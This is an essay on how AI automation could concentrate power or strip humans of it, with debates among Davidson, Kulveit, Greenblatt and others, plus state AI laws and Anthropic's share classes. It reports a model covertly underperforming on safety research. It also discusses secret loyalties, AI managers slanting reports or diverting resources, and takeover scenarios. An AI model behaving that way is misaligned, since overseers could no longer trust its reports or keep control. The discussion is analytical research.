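Hadshar calls the remaining route epistemic interference, which means undermining people's ability to understand what is happening. In a fictional example from the profile, the US president tries to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models produced by a council that relies on one company's AI predict disaster if the merger is blocked. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, which mostly run on weaker versions of the same two companies' models, and hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest. The president's proposal quietly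 fails.

The routes reinforce one another. Money buys influence over information, and people who can't tell what is going on are less able to oppose a power grab. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how elections could continue even as power became concentrated. Political parties might choose their candidates with the help of AI from the big technology companies, and candidates might compete to offer the largest handouts. Voters would get richer while a small group decided foreign policy and investment.

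However, large firms don't always get their way. Companies need governments to enforce their contracts and protect their data centres, and a state that depends on a firm's taxes can still seize its assets. In 2026, according to Nolan, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. These episodes are evidence that having the most advanced AI doesn't yet put a company beyond political control, but they are weaker evidence about a future in which the government also relies on that company for most of its revenue and advice.

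Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving, she would worry about moderate concentration of power, within the historical range, rather than extreme concentration. In *New 80k problem profile*, she describes her account as an interim overview and notes that people who work on the problem disagree about whether deliberate power-seeking or economic pressure matters more.

### Could machines and outsiders do the checking?

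Automated workers could still refuse some orders. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, to refuse to help insert secret loyalties into AI systems, and to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. Such workers could in some ways restrain a leader better than people do, because they would have no shares to protect and no families to threaten, and if one copy refused an order, every other copy would refuse it too.

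But legality can be hard to judge. Forethought asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires, or when it lacks the context to tell whether an order is illegal. And some dangerous acts may be legal. An AI that reports its users could be mistaken, so somebody would have to investigate its reports. Whoever controls the training can also weaken the rules, which is easier to justify if the rules slow ordinary work.

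Owners can't assume that AI will obey, either. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that one of the company's models had covertly done worse work on some safety research. Someone has to check what the system actually does, whether the owner wants AI that always obeys or the public wants AI that sometimes refuses.

Regulators, courts and auditors could do some of that checking, because they don't work for the firm. Three American states have passed laws they could use to do it. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

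| Law | In effect from | What it requires or protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 |

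California's whistleblower protection would be of little use at a fully automated firm, where there might be no human insider to protect except the owner. An AI manager could still file incident reports, but regulators would find it harder to discover that the company had left something out, because no engineer who knew about the incident could contradict the official account, as one can today.

Outside audits don't depend on a company having human staff, so Illinois's approach should survive automation better. Forethought wants auditors looking for secret loyalties to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the code and records of how the company built it. Even with that access, auditors whose own AI was much weaker than the company's might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

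The penalties may also be too small to deter a giant firm. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. All three laws focus on companies that develop frontier AI, so they would do little to make an automated retailer more transparent if it rents its AI.

Stronger outside checks would also shift power towards whoever runs them. Hadshar gives the example of a company that secretly adds a way to disable its AI if a government uses the AI to seize power. An audit that removed every hidden loyalty would also remove that safeguard. Forethought would therefore spread information and authority among legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and several AI companies.

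It also recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, with separate human teams controlling different stages of the work. That would keep people in place who can refuse orders and report wrongdoing, but a company that followed this advice would not be fully automated. It would have to pay staff that its competitors didn't have, so the arrangement would be more likely to last if the law required it of every company.

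## Would power gather in a few owners or leave human hands?

Imagine a food company that grows, ships and sells a fifth of a country's groceries. AI does all the work and makes every decision. The human shareholders elect a board, collect dividends and read a short report each quarter, but no human understands why the company buys one port and closes another. When the AI management proposes selling farmland to pay for data centres and reports that it expects higher profits, the shareholders approve, as they always have.

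Whether the shareholders hold any power depends on what would have happened if they had refused to sell the farmland. If the AI would have kept it, they control the company roughly as a patient controls their treatment, by relying on an expert and keeping the right to say no. If the AI would have found another way to sell, or had slanted the report so that nobody would refuse, the vote was a formality. As long as the shareholders kept approving, nobody outside could tell which was true. Even if the shareholders are in control, most people who eat the company's food have no say.

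### Why Davidson expects humans to stay in control

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, thinks automation would concentrate power but probably wouldn't take it from everyone. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he goes through Kulveit and colleagues' arguments about the economy, culture and the state.

Davidson agrees that people would stop earning wages. But when a company stops paying staff, that money goes to its owners, who are human, though only a small fraction of humans own much. They wouldn't need to be clever investors, because AI could invest for them. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would lead to AIs owning capital, because a person who lets an AI make money for them without interfering can compete just as well as an AI that makes money for itself.

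Davidson expects that most AIs would stay poor even if the law let them earn wages. Anyone could create another AI worker for the price of its computing power, so competition would push wages down until they barely covered the cost of running one, leaving the AI nothing to save. If wages stayed higher, governments could tax more than half and give the money to people.

AI might produce nearly all the culture people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to pay for. Davidson accepts that some would fall for addictive or manipulative content. He expects others to see them doing badly and to copy people who are flourishing. He doesn't present this as proof, and it is the least convincing step in his argument, since people often fail to copy habits they admire.

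Davidson's biggest concession is that a government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to look after them, so power could gather at the top without anyone staging a coup. But he can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would then lose that power. In his view, truthful AI advisers would warn them, and repeated dealings with one another would make cooperation easier because anyone who broke an agreement could expect retaliation. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AIs competed and come out later to control the winnings.

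Davidson's rough guess is that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But for people who own no shares, rule by a few owners might be nearly as bad as all humans losing power.

### How everyone could lose control anyway

Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, companies know how to build truthful AI that serves its users, but customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political party. Honest warnings about AI make its developers look bad, so the developers stop offering truthful AI on that subject. Executives don't want to admit this even to themselves, and they use the same flattering systems. Governments choose AI that justifies their policies. When a disaster approaches, nobody in charge gets a clear warning. A few people keep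 honest advisers and look after their wealth, but they own less than 1% of all wealth and lose every vote.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still did not think it very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. He adds that a company's employees would want truthful AI for themselves, and the company could run it internally. A fully automated company would have no employees to ask for it, so this safeguard would depend on the owners.

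In another version, developers have only partly solved alignment. Their AIs don't seek power, but they spend most of what they produce on things no human values. About 20 frontier companies and several rival blocs of countries compete, and anyone who refuses to use these AIs falls behind. To agree on a halt, countries would have to let rivals' AIs inspect their training data and code, which none will do. Davidson thinks this could happen but doubts that alignment would stay half-solved for long, because millions of AIs could work on it for years. If those AIs sabotaged the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI seeking power.

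### Can legal power become ceremonial?

Owners have property only as long as a state protects it. Kulveit, replying to Davidson, thinks people in stable countries forget this, and that the state would matter even more once nobody could live on wages. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. Another contributor, answering for Kulveit, pointed out that people who lose their savings can live on wages if they can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good answer because property would depend on the state as much as it does now, but people would have no wages to fall back on if the state failed them.

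David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that people living on a state income might have to become something like full-time activists. Without jobs, they could improve their position only by persuading the government to give their group more.

Kulveit also doubts that formal power would remain real power. The predecessors of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, were collecting customs duties by about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say over these duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect it in the King's name, but he can't spend it. The owners of automated firms might likewise receive income on paper while having little influence over its source or use.

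Kulveit expects organisations to align their AI with the institution instead of its leader. If a government's AI serves the state, the president may end up signing whatever it drafts. If it serves the president personally, as in Forethought's idea of singular loyalty, the country moves towards dictatorship, which Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't notice that they were losing power and change the AI's goals. But a president who could change those goals alone would already have the personal control that everyone else has reason to fear.

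One weakness of the royal comparison, as another contributor to the discussion explained, is that kings rarely gave up power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded. His son James II was overthrown, and the king who replaced him accepted tighter limits. After Louis XVI was executed in France, British monarchs had good reason to give up the rest of their power peacefully. On this reading, the closest parallel is AI seizing some countries by force and the others surrendering, which is much more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual loss of influence. Also, the power that kings lost went to other humans, so the British Crown is good evidence that a legal owner can become a figurehead, but not that humans as a group can.

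The same contributor thinks persuasion played a smaller part. French aristocrats read Voltaire even though he attacked their privileges, because few writers on their side were as witty. AI could end that shortage of talent. Even if groups defending human power paid for only 1% of what AI wrote, their material might be about as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose the ideas they preferred.

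Kulveit is less confident about that choice, because culture shapes what people prefer. He notes that people with very little money can influence billionaires through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI that produces culture. But the owners may be shareholders in companies that compete for clicks, and few shareholders will check what their company publishes.

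A co-author of the paper objected that Davidson treats the economy, culture and the state too separately. People with less money have less influence over media and politics. AI-written media could persuade voters that handing over power is wise, and new laws could then reduce people's income further. Davidson asked why people wouldn't instead use their money, votes and cultural influence to protect one another. That works best for those who start with plenty of all three, so it is less reassuring for low-paid workers.

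Even the billionaire might give up control knowingly. The co-author imagines leaders accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Leaders who refuse may fall behind. They could agree to refuse together, but they would have to settle how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously fair. Truthful advisers help only if leaders listen, and leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones.

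### Could AIs dilute human ownership?

Kulveit's reply also cites Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who argues that owning everything at the start doesn't guarantee owning it later. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and dominated politics. They were well placed to buy the factories and railways, but much of the new wealth went to industrialists. Duvenaud made the same comparison in his interview with Robert Wiblin.

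Millidge gives several reasons why this happened and could happen again. Much of the growth came from new businesses, and no investor could buy a share of every one. Some also needed little outside money, because a founder could borrow enough for one factory and use its profits to build the next. Landlords knew what a field would yield, but not what a factory on it would earn, so they couldn't charge the factory owner the full value of the site. Human investors would have the same trouble judging businesses started by AIs, so the AIs could keep some of the gains.

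Human owners could gradually lose most of the economy to AIs even if each loss were small. If AIs keep 1% of the owners' share in each round of investment, owners who start with the whole economy have 0.99ⁿ of it after n rounds. Their share halves after about 69 rounds and falls to a tenth after about 229. Halving would take about 69 years if each round took a year, but less than six years if each took a month. The owners could still get much richer. If the economy grew tenfold while their share halved, they would have five times their original wealth.

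The calculation holds only if AIs keep what they earn. When industrialists overtook aristocrats, humans still owned all wealth. A fully automated firm owned by people would also pass its profits to people, so a successful new firm might make its rivals' owners poorer without making humans as a whole poorer. If Davidson is right that AI wages would only cover running costs, no wealth would pass from humans to AIs.

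A critic in the discussion replied that, by this reasoning, companies would never grow, because competition would push their revenue down to their costs. But some companies earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, though he thinks they might come close.

A tax could stop the decline. Suppose that in each round AIs gain 1% of human wealth, while the government takes 4% of AI wealth and gives it to people. The human share would settle at 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, instead of falling towards zero. But the government would have to be willing to collect the tax and able to find the wealth. The same critic thinks AIs could blur the line between their own consumption and business spending, much as companies do to reduce their taxes.

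AIs could use that trick without owning anything. An AI manager that keeps buying more computing power than the business needs is deciding where the money goes, even if humans own every share. The food company's data centres could be a sensible investment or something the management wants for itself. Davidson accepts that this could tip an economy towards what AIs prefer, so it threatens his view more than AI wages do.

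The decline of the aristocracy can also be a reason for optimism. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post announcing the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, pointed out that most people don't regard that decline as bad. Industrial growth made most other people better off, and individual aristocrats didn't necessarily suffer. Barnett thinks people could similarly gain from trading with AIs that have their own goals, and that the AIs' interests may also deserve moral weight. When asked what people would have to trade, he said they could live off property, as retirees do, with the law protecting them from more powerful AIs. His argument is about whether losing power would be bad, not whether it would happen. It also relies on property rights that Kulveit expects to become less secure.

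### Can shareholders control what they don't understand?

Owners could lose control of a company well before they lose their wealth. Millidge notes that managers know far more about a business than its investors, who can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. Patel expects automation to widen this gap in knowledge, because AI managers would suddenly know everything.

Shareholders today often make money from companies they don't understand. Most people with a pension fund, for example, couldn't describe what its companies do. But these investors benefit from employees who can expose a dishonest manager, and a fully automated firm would have no employees.

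Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects self-interest to protect the owners. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they would vote against arrangements that took it away. They could do this without cooperating with their rivals. They could also ask an AI whether a plan would weaken their control, and Greenblatt thinks they would get useful advice unless the AI was misaligned.

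In reply, a defender of Kulveit and colleagues' argument described two competing teams of humans and AIs. One team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other asks for the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defender expects the cautious one to lose.

Greenblatt answered that if AI is aligned, keeping humans in charge barely weakens a team's ability to compete. The cautious team's AI can compete just as hard and let its humans decide later how to use what it wins. Keeping people alive would also take few resources, since feeding everyone takes around 1% of world output today. The cautious team would therefore have nearly a 50% chance of winning.

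Caution is a greater disadvantage if alignment is unsolved. In Greenblatt's example, the cautious team is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it spends one month on safety. It can then win only if it started more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance. If the safety work has a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance of winning with humans still in charge is one in six.

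Greenblatt treats that month as a one-time loss, after which aligned AI could help keep its successors aligned. His opponent expects the loss to recur with each new system, because proving that an AI is safe would remain expensive and rivals could skip the proof. If so, careful owners would fall further behind with every generation, even if all their AIs had behaved well. Greenblatt's argument is strongest for an owner with a large stake and an AI adviser that the management doesn't control, and a small shareholder in the food company might have neither.

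### What buying shares gives the public

In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one contributor objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That is no longer true of Anthropic, which went public on Nasdaq in November 2026. The objection still partly holds, because business partners such as Amazon and Google held shares before the public could buy any.

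The new shareholders also got very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, divides ownership and votes among five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the classes work together.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
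| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

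According to the filing, Class A shareholders will usually be unable to change the result of a vote. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but they can keep their say over the controlling vote even if they give away 98% of their shares. So a founder could give up nearly all the income from the company and still keep power over it.

The structure also restrains the founders. Trustees with no financial stake choose most of the board. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their controlling share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The controlling share disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, seven founders and a five-seat trust, which had one empty seat in October, mainly hold formal control.

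Unequal voting rights are common in other companies too. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

These arrangements limit what wider share ownership could do about concentrated power. Davidson suggests governments could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. That could provide an income without new state payments each year. But if people invested in companies with voting rules like Anthropic's, they would have no more control over automated firms than before. A government that wanted citizens to have a say would also need to ensure their shares carried enough votes to replace the board.
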